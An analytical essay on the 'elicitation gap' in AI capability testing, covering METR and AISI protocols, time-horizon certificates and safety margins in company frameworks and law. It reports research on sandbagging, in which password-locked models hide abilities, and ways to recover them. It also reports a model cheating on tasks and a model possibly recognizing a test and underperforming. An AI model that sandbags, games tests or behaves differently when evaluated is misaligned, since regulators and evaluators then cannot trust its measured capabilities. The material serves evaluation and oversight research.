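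The developer of a hosted model can retrain it too, but a regulator can require a new test before the new version goes on sale. The developer can also watch for risky uses and cut off access, as Davidson and colleagues suggest. Neither safeguard works once the weights are public, since anyone can keep a copy and retrain it in private. For this reason, OpenAI accepts in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that assessing an open release should include the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model.

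## Can more thorough testing close the gap?

An evaluator can try many of these improvements before issuing a certificate and measure the horizon using the best ones. A few weeks of skilled work can remove much of the gap that comes from known techniques, but not the part that comes from techniques nobody has invented yet.

### METR's elicitation guidelines

METR published elicitation guidelines alongside its 2024 experiments on GPT-4. The guidelines are meant to produce a score that reflects what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without the evaluator having to do all of that work. The evaluator studies why the model failed and gives it credit for failures that someone could easily fix.

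The process starts with basic elicitation, in which the evaluator fine-tunes the model to follow instructions, use tools and act as an agent, and gives it the best scaffold available. At a minimum, the agent needs room to reason, a command line, and some way to manage tasks too long for its context window. A new model that is noticeably worse than its predecessors at basic skills, such as formatting commands correctly, needs more work before the actual evaluation.

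The evaluator then runs the agent on a development set, reads the failed runs and sorts the failures.

| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The agent submits its answer unchecked with most of its tokens unspent | Fix it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The agent reasons incorrectly about a difficult technical point | Count it as a failure |
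| Tradeoff | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it as if it were spurious, or count whatever remains after work on the development set as a failure |

A failure is spurious if it comes from a habit that consistently errs in the same direction and that an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct. For example, an agent that always underestimates how hard tasks are may need only an extra sentence in its prompt. If the agent errs in both directions, its judgment is poor and the failure is real.

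The evaluator stops making targeted fixes after eliminating all spurious failures on the development set and making some effort to address every major cause of failure. If new causes keep appearing, addressing the five biggest is enough. The agent then attempts a held-out test set, where the evaluator still corrects spurious failures but not real ones.

Sorting spurious failures from real ones can change the measured horizon a great deal. Suppose an agent with a slope b of 0.6 succeeds in four of ten runs at eight-hour tasks, and two of its six failures are spurious. Counting both as successes raises its success rate from 40% to 60%. If the odds of success improve by the same factor at every task length, the horizon becomes about two and a half times as long. But an agent that gets past a spurious failure may still fail later in the task. If only one of the two runs succeeds after a fix,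 the horizon becomes about 1.6 times as long. Rerunning the tasks is therefore more accurate than counting spurious failures as successes.

METR did a smaller version of this exercise for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. After reading failed runs, METR identified seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed abilities the scaffold didn't provide. Leaving them out raised the 50% horizon by 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR warns that this procedure biases the estimate upward, because METR looked for faults only in tasks the model had failed.

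The guidelines also include checks for mistakes in the elicitation. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the fixes were too specific. Frequent failures on easy tasks suggest that the set-up is still faulty. At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically. They don't have to rule out that another team could try a hundred ideas and find one that works. METR suggests asking another team to try to improve the model, to test how reliable such declarations are.

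METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do all this within a month. It had not yet tried the full procedure, and called its recommendations reasoned guesses. A month may be too short for an unfamiliar type of model. METR could not confidently put an upper bound on o1-preview's abilities in the time it had access, partly because many failures still looked fixable after it had improved the scaffold.

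### AISI's protocol and minimum informative budgets

Elicitation is partly a craft, so two teams can test the same model and get results that are hard to compare. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist the institute wrote to make its own teams more consistent. Researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They fix obvious failures, make sure the model has suitable tools, and work through the known prompting techniques. They also report the attempts that didn't help. This record is useful for a certificate because twenty failed attempts to improve a score are better evidence of a small gap than no attempts.

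NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of governments, builds on AISI's protocol. It recommends dividing test items into three sets: a handful for exploration, 70 to 80% for tuning, and 20 to 30% for the final score. The guidance is mainly for tests simpler than agent tasks. If an evaluator split the tasks this way to measure a time horizon, only six to nine of METR's 31 tasks of eight hours or more would be left for the final measurement. This would reduce the elicitation gap but increase sampling uncertainty. With a quarter as many unrelated task families, the confidence interval would be about twice as wide on a logarithmic scale.

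NAAIMES calls these percentages a rule of thumb, because the number of tuning items matters more than their share. A small development set like METR's may be enough if the failures in it are typical.

AISI is also trying to work out how many tokens a test needs. Its July report describes plans to find "minimum informative budgets" by raising a model's token budget until the model stops solving harder tasks. Below that point, a failure may only mean that the agent had too few tokens. Because large budgets are expensive, AISI is also developing ways to predict their results from cheaper runs. METR's experience with Opus 4.5 in Claude Code shows that such predictions can be wrong, since the curve up to 8 million tokens suggested further gains that never came.

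A model's reach can also stop rising because the suite has run out of hard tasks, as AISI's did for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Giving the evaluator an advantage

Trying more configurations raises the lower bound, but a user may still find a better one. The evaluator can guard against this by testing with advantages that users won't have, such as a model that doesn't refuse, permission to fine-tune it, or a much larger token budget. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends giving outside evaluators at least a "helpful-only" model, one trained to comply with every request, and switching off any safeguards that act while the model runs.

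Let c+ be the evaluator's configuration. Its true horizon h(c+) is an upper bound on what users can achieve if

h(c) ≤ h(c+) for every configuration c that users can build.

Nobody can check every c, but the inequality is plausible if the evaluator has a large enough advantage. Suppose users are limited to 2.5 million tokens per attempt and the evaluator tests with 50 million. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, increasing the budget by that much raised the frontier horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Users would need a scaffold that made the horizon seven times as long to beat the evaluator's figure on their smaller budget. None of the scaffold comparisons from 2026 found a gain of that size, so 14 hours is a plausible upper bound for these users.

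On METR's software tasks, by contrast, quadrupling the budget barely changed Opus 4.5's horizon. An evaluator with the larger budget would have had almost no advantage over users, and users with a modestly better scaffold could have gotten more out of the model than the evaluator did. Similarly, testing a version that doesn't refuse gives the evaluator no advantage when the released model never refuses, as with gpt-oss on OpenAI's cybersecurity tests.

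The evaluator's advantage also shrinks as tokens get cheaper. With prices halving every year, users could afford the evaluator's twentyfold budget in a little over four years. If the weights leak, the advantage may disappear immediately, since attackers may spend more on fine-tuning than the evaluator did.

Good access to a model doesn't help if the tests themselves fail. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with access to a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual guardrails), the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up Codex. But the model cheated so often that METR could not settle on a horizon. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours if those runs were discarded, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR had to rely on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the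 model was not far beyond the state of the art.

Evaluators also depend on developers for access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models, along with the models' raw reasoning and other non-public information. But any of them could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it, and METR admits that its need for good working relationships affected some of its decisions. A regulator would need the power to require access, because the developers with the most to hide could otherwise decline.

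### What must be true for a test to give an upper bound?

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, analyzes when a test result can serve as an upper bound, starting with misuse by people. The evaluator's red team, which plays the part of attackers, has to be at least as capable as the real ones. A red team of a hundred full-time contractors probably has more people and more skill than the likely pool of lone terrorists, but it can't match the whole community that works on open models, which will keep finding better scaffolds and training methods.

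Redwood therefore recommends forecasting how methods will improve and repeating the tests as they change. Retesting works while the model stays on the developer's secure servers, because the developer can still restrict the model if a new test gives a worrying result.

The model might also do better in real use than in the test because something held it back during the test. An evaluator can try to prevent this by prompting a helpful-only model, on the assumption that helpfulness training has already removed whatever would hold the model back. This assumption is reasonable for a general reluctance to do harmful things, which the training would have corrected on many tasks, but less reasonable for a habit that appears only on a few tasks the training never included. For such habits, the evaluator has to argue that they are unlikely or fine-tune the model on the ability in question.

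Fine-tuning relies on a different set of assumptions:

- A model that would underperform on the test tasks also underperforms on the training tasks.
- The training signal rewards the better performance.
- Training removes the underperformance, and the improvement carries over to the test.

Each of these can fail for mundane reasons. Suppose the evaluator has ten dangerous tasks and randomly chooses five for training. If the model holds back on only one task, and that task is in the test half, training never corrects the behavior. Human demonstrations can also teach a model to work in a way that doesn't suit it. On RE-Bench, for example, agents check their score about eight times as often as people do, so imitating people might make them worse. Reinforcement learning can't reward the best work if human graders don't recognize it.

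These problems are probably worse for long tasks. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, one demonstration of a 40-hour task costs $4,800, so an evaluator may be able to afford only a few. Redwood Research also points out that a model might learn as it works through a month-long task, even if developers have no practical way to train that ability directly. Redwood accepts that elicitation may not remove all underperformance, provided a safety margin covers the rest.

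### Can evaluators recover a hidden ability?

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To test whether elicitation can overcome it, they train a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. They use the password to measure what the model can do, then check whether an evaluator without it gets the same performance.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues gave one team five models, two of which were hiding an ability. After up to 160 hours of work without training the models, the team had classified only one of the five correctly. When it could also train them, it got two right, still slightly worse than guessing.

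Recovering the ability was much easier than detecting that it was hidden. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in both sandbagging models, while prompting was unreliable. The same training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so it was a poor detector of sandbagging. This hardly matters for a certificate, because the evaluator needs to know how well the model can do and can use the higher score without knowing why the first one was low.

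The training had to use the right kind of task. Demonstrations from tasks on which the models weren't hiding anything did not restore the ability. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model only on short coding problems therefore can't assume that this would reveal an ability hidden on other kinds of task.

Later work confirms that known techniques can recover abilities hidden in this way. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning on a few correct demonstrations as the most widely used method. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) adjusted the internal activity of eleven password-locked models and recovered 94 to 101% of the difference between the models' scores when hiding their abilities and when answering honestly. They also found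 that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each produced a different internal pattern of underperformance, so a correction designed for one may not work on another.

These results may not apply to a model that deliberately underperforms without being trained to. Taylor and colleagues warn that an ability locked with a password may be easier to recover, and both of their sandbagging models came from the same base model. Their tests also had clear correct answers. A single worked answer may restore performance on a set of questions, but these studies did not test whether the ability to do a week of open-ended work can be recovered.

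### METR's assurance checklist

Evaluators need some information that only the developer has. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it introduced a list of assurances that it asks the developer to give. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

METR used a similar list of assurances for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It said the measured abilities were consistent with the growth in training compute, and that it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's main results. It also said it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. Other assurances covered whether the model had easy opportunities to sabotage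 safety work inside OpenAI.

The assurance about elicitation is the most relevant to the gap, because a developer may have a much better scaffold that outsiders have never seen. But it covers only gains that are drastic and already known. A 50% longer horizon could determine whether a certificate is granted and still not count as drastic.

METR did not verify OpenAI's statements. It looked for signs of sandbagging in the model's reasoning and found none, though it called this evidence weak. It also tried other scaffolds, including Codex, where the model's estimated horizon was below an hour. A developer can also give incorrect assurances by mistake. When METR asked Anthropic for similar assurances, METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about how its training might affect the monitoring of a model's reasoning.

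### How often do published results state their elicitation?

A regulator relying on published tests would usually not know which configuration the researchers had used. For *Frontier Lag*, an audit first published in May and revised in September, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to examine 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, education, coding, science and other fields. They could also analyze the full text of about a quarter of the papers.

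Of the 3,052 papers whose full text could be assessed, only 36 (1.18%) stated every setting that applied to the model tested. Most papers described how they had prompted the model, but only 21.2% of papers testing a model capable of extended reasoning said whether that feature was on. Of the papers testing a model that could use tools, 5.6% said whether the model had access to any. The share of papers that stated every setting rose slowly, from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in early 2026.

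Poor reporting makes the elicitation gap hard to study, because readers can treat a later, higher score as evidence of better elicitation only if they know what changed. But an omitted setting doesn't mean the researchers elicited the model badly, and METR and AISI describe their set-ups in far more detail than the typical paper in this audit.

Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how much weaker testing could lower a score. They start from 80.8% on a coding benchmark and apply nine successive downgrades, such as removing tools, which reduce it to 9.9%. Several of these steps also switch to an older model, and six of the nine are rough estimates, so the total drop isn't the elicitation gap of any one model. Gringras and Salahshoor also propose a 13-item reporting checklist, which would at least let a regulator see what a test left out.

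### What testing can't reach

Over the life of a certificate, the elicitation gap is the product of two factors,

G = G_known × G_new

where G_known is the gain from configurations that people could already build on the day of the test, and G_new is the further gain from whatever becomes possible before the certificate expires. Thorough testing can bring G_known close to 1. It can remove faults in the scaffold, refusals, tight token budgets and the lack of well-understood fine-tuning, and it can probably recover the kinds of hidden ability that researchers have studied so far. How close it gets to 1 depends on the evaluator's skill, time and access.

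The scaffold problem that first held back o1-preview was part of G_known. The later gain over GPT-4o from reasoning training was part of G_new, because an outside evaluator had no such method to try when GPT-4o came out in May 2024. OpenAI may already have been developing it, in which case only the company could have warned the evaluator.

Falling prices also contribute to G_new, but an evaluator can account for them in advance by testing with the budget that people will probably be able to afford when the certificate expires. An evaluator can't do the same for scaffolds and training methods that haven't been invented yet. Suppose a model has a measured horizon of 10 hours, thorough testing raises it to 14, and a training method invented a year later doubles it to 28. The model would pass a 24-hour limit under either test and exceed it a year later.

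## How do existing safety rules allow for later gains?

A rule can allow for later gains by raising the measured score, lowering the limit, or requiring new tests. Existing rules rely mostly on new tests. The few that adjust a score or a limit rarely specify by how much.

### METR's example protocol

In March 2024, METR published an example protocol for deciding whether it is safe to keep, use, release or scale up a model. It covers systems that can carry out harmful tasks from start to finish on their own, including stolen models that someone has fine-tuned for the purpose. The developer measures the model, adjusts the score for whatever could raise it later, such as more elicitation, and then compares the adjusted score with a threshold.

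The score was an early form of the time horizon. METR sorted its tasks into seven levels, each with tasks four times as long as the level below, from 1–4 minutes up to 64–256 hours. The agent's average success rates at the seven levels add up to a total L, and its horizon in hours is

H = 4^L / 60

An agent that succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks at the first five levels, and on none above them, has an L of 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours. If better elicitation added a total of 50 percentage points across the levels, L would rise by 0.5 and the horizon would double.

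The right adjustment depends on the developer's plans. A developer has to allow for possible fine-tuning by others before it publishes a model's weights, and for a larger model's abilities before it trains that model. METR gave no figure for either case. For elicitation, it pointed to its experiments on GPT-4 and suggested that similar experiments could show how the horizon grows with elicitation effort.

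For models with a horizon under one hour, METR thought it unlikely that any of these actions would carry a substantial risk of catastrophe (more than 0.1%), even if the developer then scaled the model up fourfold. This is the closest precedent for a horizon limit, and it includes an allowance for later gains. METR called the limit very conservative and said it could not yet defend a more exact one. The one-hour figure doesn't apply to METR's current horizons, which come from different tasks and a different formula.

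The protocol deals with sampling uncertainty separately. A developer that must be 95% confident that a model is below a threshold either repeats the tasks until the whole confidence interval is below it or treats the model as above it. METR saw little benefit in requiring 99% confidence, because most of the uncertainty is about whether the threshold is in the right place.

### Lowering the trigger

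Based on their survey of post-training enhancements, Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer" in 2023, under which protective measures start below the level of capability considered dangerous. They also noted that many enhancements work only once a model is large enough, so experience with small models may understate how much later techniques will improve large ones.

For a single limit, raising the score has the same effect as lowering the trigger. For example, doubling a horizon before comparing it with 24 hours is equivalent to comparing the original figure with 12 hours. But a lower trigger usually applies to every system, while an adjusted score can include a larger margin for a model with public weights than for one that users can reach only through an interface.

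Anthropic specified a numerical buffer in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company must add safeguards. Its tests were meant to warn while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) away from the dangerous level. Anthropic planned to retest after every fourfold increase, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. The sixfold buffer was therefore mainly an allowance for larger models, and Anthropic relied on the three-month interval for improvements to an existing model.

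### What replaced Anthropic's buffer

Later versions of the policy dropped the sixfold figure. Anthropic would retest after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. It relied on informal forecasts of whether the results were likely to improve before the next test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) states that version 2.2 would have scored higher with the original buffer.

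Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, removed the company's unilateral commitments to pause. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that version 3.2, from April, no longer lists in advance the tests that would show that a model has crossed a threshold for chemical or biological weapons. Instead, the policy calls for a compelling argument that the model does not significantly raise the likelihood of catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams. Without a fixed test, evaluators can't allow for better elicitation by raising a score or lowering a limit, so any allowance has to be part of the argument.

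Anthropic ran trials of how much a model's help improves people's scores on biological protocols, and preregistered a twofold improvement as the threshold. Claude Opus 4.5 produced a 1.97-fold improvement, so even a 2% safety margin would have put it over the threshold. Anterola and colleagues point out that the trials were small and had no published confidence intervals. Opus 4.6 then did slightly worse than Opus 4.5, which could be noise, or could mean that the newer model recognized the test and underperformed.

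Companies sometimes create a margin by treating a model as having crossed a capability threshold when they are unsure whether it has. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower biological threshold, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having "High" biological capability, although it said it had no definitive evidence. This is a sensible precaution when results are ambiguous, but it helps less with a badly elicited model, because poor elicitation can make a model look clearly safe.

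### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI commits to allowing for this in its assessments but doesn't give a numerical margin. The "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks already includes some elicitation because it refers to what a model can do with tools, so testing the model without them would not measure what the threshold describes.

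Google DeepMind uses early-warning evaluations with alert thresholds, which should flag a model before it reaches a critical level. The distance between the alert threshold and the critical level is in effect a margin. But the September 2025 version of its framework defines the critical level for cyberattacks in words, as help that leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale", so outsiders can't work out how large the margin is. That version also weakened a promise to update the safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough, after release. Stelling and colleagues found that the wording changed from *will* update to *may* update.

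Developers can also test borderline models more thoroughly. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes developers who run part of a benchmark first, then run the rest if the initial results approach a level of concern. The report treats proper elicitation as a condition for valid results.

The same report says a developer can clear a new model by showing that it scores lower than an older one already judged safe. This works only if the developer elicits both models equally well. Even then, a new model that scores lower with a small token budget could score higher with a large one.

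### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues scored the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria. Three of these bear directly on later gains: whether a company justifies that its elicitation matches what attackers could do, how often it retests, and how it accounts for post-training enhancements. For full marks on the third, a company has to document its method or state a margin for enhancements that appear after the test, with a justification based on how fast earlier ones arrived. The margin should also reflect the type of model, because extra computation at the time of use helps reasoning models more.

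| Company | Elicitation matches attackers | Frequency of retests | Post-training enhancements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| Meta | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| G42 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Magic | 0% | 50% | 0% |

The other four companies (Amazon, Nvidia, xAI and Cohere) scored no more than 25% on any of the three. For post-training enhancements, Anthropic got its 50% for considering widely accessible enhancements when it assesses a model, and Microsoft for promising to retest at least every six months to see what fine-tuning and tools have added. Even these scores, the best for post-training enhancements, were not for a numerical margin.

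Ten of the twelve also scored 10% or less on tracking changes outside the company, such as the falling cost of elicitation. A company that doesn't track these changes may not notice that a result is out of date until its next scheduled test, and most of the twelve had no firm schedule.

The scores measure companies' written commitments. A company may test more or less often than its framework requires. The assessment covers the 2025 versions of the frameworks, so Anthropic's perfect score for frequency applies to a policy it has since replaced.

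### What the laws require

The clearest legal precedent is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers of the most capable models can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires them to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for possible improvements in a model's capabilities after the assessment, and for the possibility that the tests did not elicit the model's full capabilities. The Code does not set the margin's size, but requires it to be appropriate to the risk. It also requires state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what people misusing the model could realistically achieve.

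According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars in damage. This definition is based on harm and doesn't specify how thoroughly a developer must elicit a model's capabilities before concluding that the risk is low.

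California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. A developer could therefore be fined for ignoring a twofold margin it had promised, but not for leaving a margin out of its framework. This gives companies a reason to keep numbers out of their frameworks.

### Fixing the configuration

Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds that outsiders could check. Under the threshold for cyberattacks, a company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete AISI's 32-step network exercise at all, given 100 million tokens, a fixed scaffold and a preset number of attempts. No model from before 2026 had done so. GPT-5.5 completed the exercise in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

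The proposal fixes the configuration so that companies' results can be compared, but it makes no allowance for a better configuration. The researchers acknowledge that a model might need more than 100 million tokens to finish a task it never finishes within that limit.

The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that it doesn't depend on a single lucky run. This condition has no effect, because with the type of interval used (Clopper–Pearson), one success in any number of attempts puts the lower end above zero. Certifying that a model is below a limit requires looking at the upper end of the interval. A model that failed all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 31% at the usual 95% confidence level, even before allowing for a better scaffold.

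The proposed threshold for automated AI research is crossed if a company's models improve at least five times as fast as the historical trend over at least three months. Because METR's task suite was nearly saturated, the researchers measured progress with a composite index of benchmarks instead of the time horizon. On this index, Mythos Preview's rate of improvement was 2.7 times the trend.

Index scores may depend on the scaffold and the compute allowed. If a better set-up would mainly help newer models, the scores are lower bounds. A score above the threshold then shows that the company has crossed it, but a score below is much weaker evidence that it hasn't. Mythos Preview scored 161 and would have needed about 175 to cross, so poor elicitation would have had to hide about 14 points. That is almost as large as the 16-point gap between it and Opus 4.5, which was released four and a half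 months earlier. An effect that large seems unlikely, so in this case the result is fairly safe without a margin.

### METR's forward projection

By 2025, METR had switched to projecting how capable a developer's models could become in the following months and asking whether that would be enough to cause a catastrophe. It used this method in its reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In the second report, from November 2025, METR considered two dangers: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and AI that can acquire and keep the resources to run independently of people.

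METR used a bootstrap to generate many plausible pairs of a time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a growth rate for OpenAI's models. It projected each pair forward, starting 60 days before the release in case OpenAI had already been using similar models internally. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the results. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR thought most other reasonable extrapolations would stay below 20 hours.

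METR then argued that a 20-hour horizon would not be enough for either danger. An agent with that horizon would fail about half the time at tasks such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it, and its 80% horizon would be about a quarter as long. Speeding up research tenfold would take almost complete automation of engineering, since reviewing and correcting AI-written code in detail can take more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. Agents also tend to do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. METR didn't name a horizon at which the dangers would begin, so its conclusion depends on a judgment that 20 hours is well short of that point.

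The fivefold allowance is for new models and sampling uncertainty. Sampling uncertainty accounts for a good part of it, since the upper end of the model's confidence interval was 2.2 times the estimate. METR applied no multiplier to the tested model's estimate. It relied instead on OpenAI's assurances and on checks of particular ways the measurement could be too low. In one check, counting detected cheating as success raised the horizon by 42%, to 3 hours 50 minutes. METR judged that none of the errors it looked for was large enough to change its conclusion.

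The projection probably covers later gains on the tested model too, because an old model in a new scaffold is unlikely to overtake a new model in the same scaffold. But it would set a poor margin for a certificate, because it includes gains from training that the certified system will never receive. At a doubling time of 207 days, two years of growth would turn 2 hours 42 minutes into 31 hours, so the model would fail a 24-hour limit even if nobody could improve it.

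METR's worst case for OpenAI's models also proved less extreme than it looked. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, had a measured horizon of at least 16 hours, more than that worst case for the same month. This doesn't refute the projection, which covered only OpenAI and assumed no break in the trend, and METR had changed its task suite in the meantime. But growth has since sped up, and at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, new models would use up a fivefold allowance in a little over eight months.

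## Should a certificate include an elicitation margin?

Whether a certificate needs an elicitation margin depends mainly on what it covers. It needs one if it covers a model that other people can run in their own scaffolds, but mostly doesn't if it covers a fixed product whose scaffold, tools and token budget can't change without a new test.

### Certifying a model or a system

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed academic and regulatory definitions of "AI model" and "AI system" and found that they often leave the boundary between the two unclear. They propose that a neural-network model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. By these definitions, a new scaffold changes the system but not the model, while fine-tuning changes the model.

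Let L be the horizon limit, h(c0) the true horizon in the tested configuration, and G the elicitation gap. A system certificate is then a claim that

h(c0) < L

and a model certificate is a claim that

G × h(c0) < L

The confidence interval is enough to check whether the tested system is under the limit, but not whether the model would be under it in other configurations. Suppose the interval's upper bound is 15 hours and the limit is 24. The tested system passes, but the model passes only if no affordable configuration multiplies its horizon by more than 1.6, and a test of one configuration can't show that.

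AISI already words its results as claims about a system. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cybersecurity tasks that take experts 16 minutes. The estimate applies to AISI's own set-up, with 2.5 million tokens per task, and to tasks like those in its suite. A system certificate could use much the same wording.

The certificate would have to describe the configuration in fine detail, however. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five inexpensive models on 350 tasks. In one scaffold for programming tasks, the model wrote three programs and then chose one to submit. On average, the models did 8.6 percentage points worse this way than with a single attempt. The choosing step sometimes returned nothing usable, leaving no program to submit. Recalculating the results with a rule that submits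 the first available program in such cases turned the loss into a gain of 3.6 points at no extra cost. A certificate that left out such a rule would not specify the configuration well enough to determine the system's performance.

EU product law offers a precedent for system certificates. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, undergo a conformity assessment, and that a "substantial modification" creates a new system that needs its own assessment. A change is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Schnurr's list of changes that might matter includes new tools, agent scaffolding, and system prompts that unlock new capabilities. The high-risk rules have not been enforced yet, because EU lawmakers agreed in 2026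 to postpone them until late 2027 or 2028.

For the most capable general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, requires a safety margin instead. The chapter applies to models, not systems, but it still asks developers to consider the software that others may foreseeably build around a model and the computing resources available when it runs. Neither set of rules was written for time horizons, but together they come close to the division that a horizon certificate needs.

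### Why a model certificate needs a margin

The elicitation gap is one-sided and doesn't shrink with more tasks, so a regulator that relied on the confidence interval alone would certify some models that exceed the limit in their best configuration.

Part of the gap arises only after the test, and even some versions that exist at release may go untested. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, its author, who used to work at OpenAI, writes that companies sometimes already have specialized versions of a model and don't seem to test them. More thorough testing would cover those versions, but a regulator needs either a margin or a later test for versions that don't exist yet.

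How cautious the regulator should be depends on whether it can undo a mistake. Let q be the probability that some configuration will take the model over the limit while people still use it. Let D be the harm if the regulator has certified such a model, and C the cost of refusing a model that would have stayed below the limit. Refusing is better when

q × D > (1 − q) × C

or, equivalently, when q is greater than C / (C + D). If D is 20 times C, the regulator should refuse any model with more than about a 5% chance of exceeding the limit. Now suppose it could withdraw the certificate in time to prevent seven-eighths of the harm. D would fall to 2.5 times C, and the regulator could accept a risk of up to about 29%.

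Nobody can recall published weights, so the stricter figure applies to an open-weight model. It may also apply to a hosted model if the main worry is a single catastrophic attack, which could do all its damage before anyone withdrew the certificate.

### Objections

The limit may already include a safety margin. Davidson and colleagues describe Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. Anthropic presented these figures as conservative, with a safety buffer already included. Adding a further margin for elicitation could count the same risk twice.

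Allowing for elicitation in both the limit and the measurement can make a rule much stricter than intended. Suppose experts believe that serious danger begins at 48 hours, and a regulator sets the limit at 24 hours to allow for better scaffolds. If evaluators then double every measured horizon for the same reason, a model measured at 13 hours fails, although it would need almost a fourfold gain to become dangerous. The regulator can avoid this by publishing the horizon it considers dangerous and listing each allowance separately. An allowance for uncertainty about where the danger begins would not replace a margin for elicitation.

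**With unlimited spending, the gap has no clear upper end.** AISI found no plateau in performance on its simulated network attacks up to 100 million tokens, and users needed no particular technical skill to get the gains. Repeated attempts alone can keep improving the best result. According to *When Agents Slow Down*, keeping the best of many independent attempts gains 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in tokens. Elo is the rating scale used in chess, and a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one. Those are the odds because someone who makes ten times as many attempts as another person is ten times as likely to produce the best one. That attempt may be only slightly better, though, so Elo can rise indefinitely without a similar rise in the time horizon.

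A margin therefore has to refer to a stated cost. The security rules in the European Commission's chapter offer a possible starting point. They define a non-state attacker as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. A regulator could ask what such a group could get out of the model, but it would also have to decide how much of the money goes to each attempt. At AISI's average of about $10 for an attempt of up to 50 million tokens, a tenth of the budget would buy roughly 10,000 attempts. If the attackers need only one of these to succeed, a 50% horizon may be the wrong measure.

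**A flat margin rewards poor testing because it treats careful and careless testers alike.** Suppose two developers have equally capable models. The careful developer measures a horizon of 20 hours, and the careless one measures 10. With a margin of 1.5, their adjusted horizons are 30 and 15 hours, so only the careless developer stays under a 24-hour limit.

Differences of this size are plausible. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the open model GLM-5 solved 66% of the programming tasks with a single attempt. When it wrote two programs and the scaffold kept the one that passed more of the public examples, it solved 81%. At a slope of 0.6, that gain would correspond to a horizon about two and a half times as long. But METR (2026) found no clear advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its own scaffolds, so a large allowance for commercial scaffolds would have been excessive in that case.

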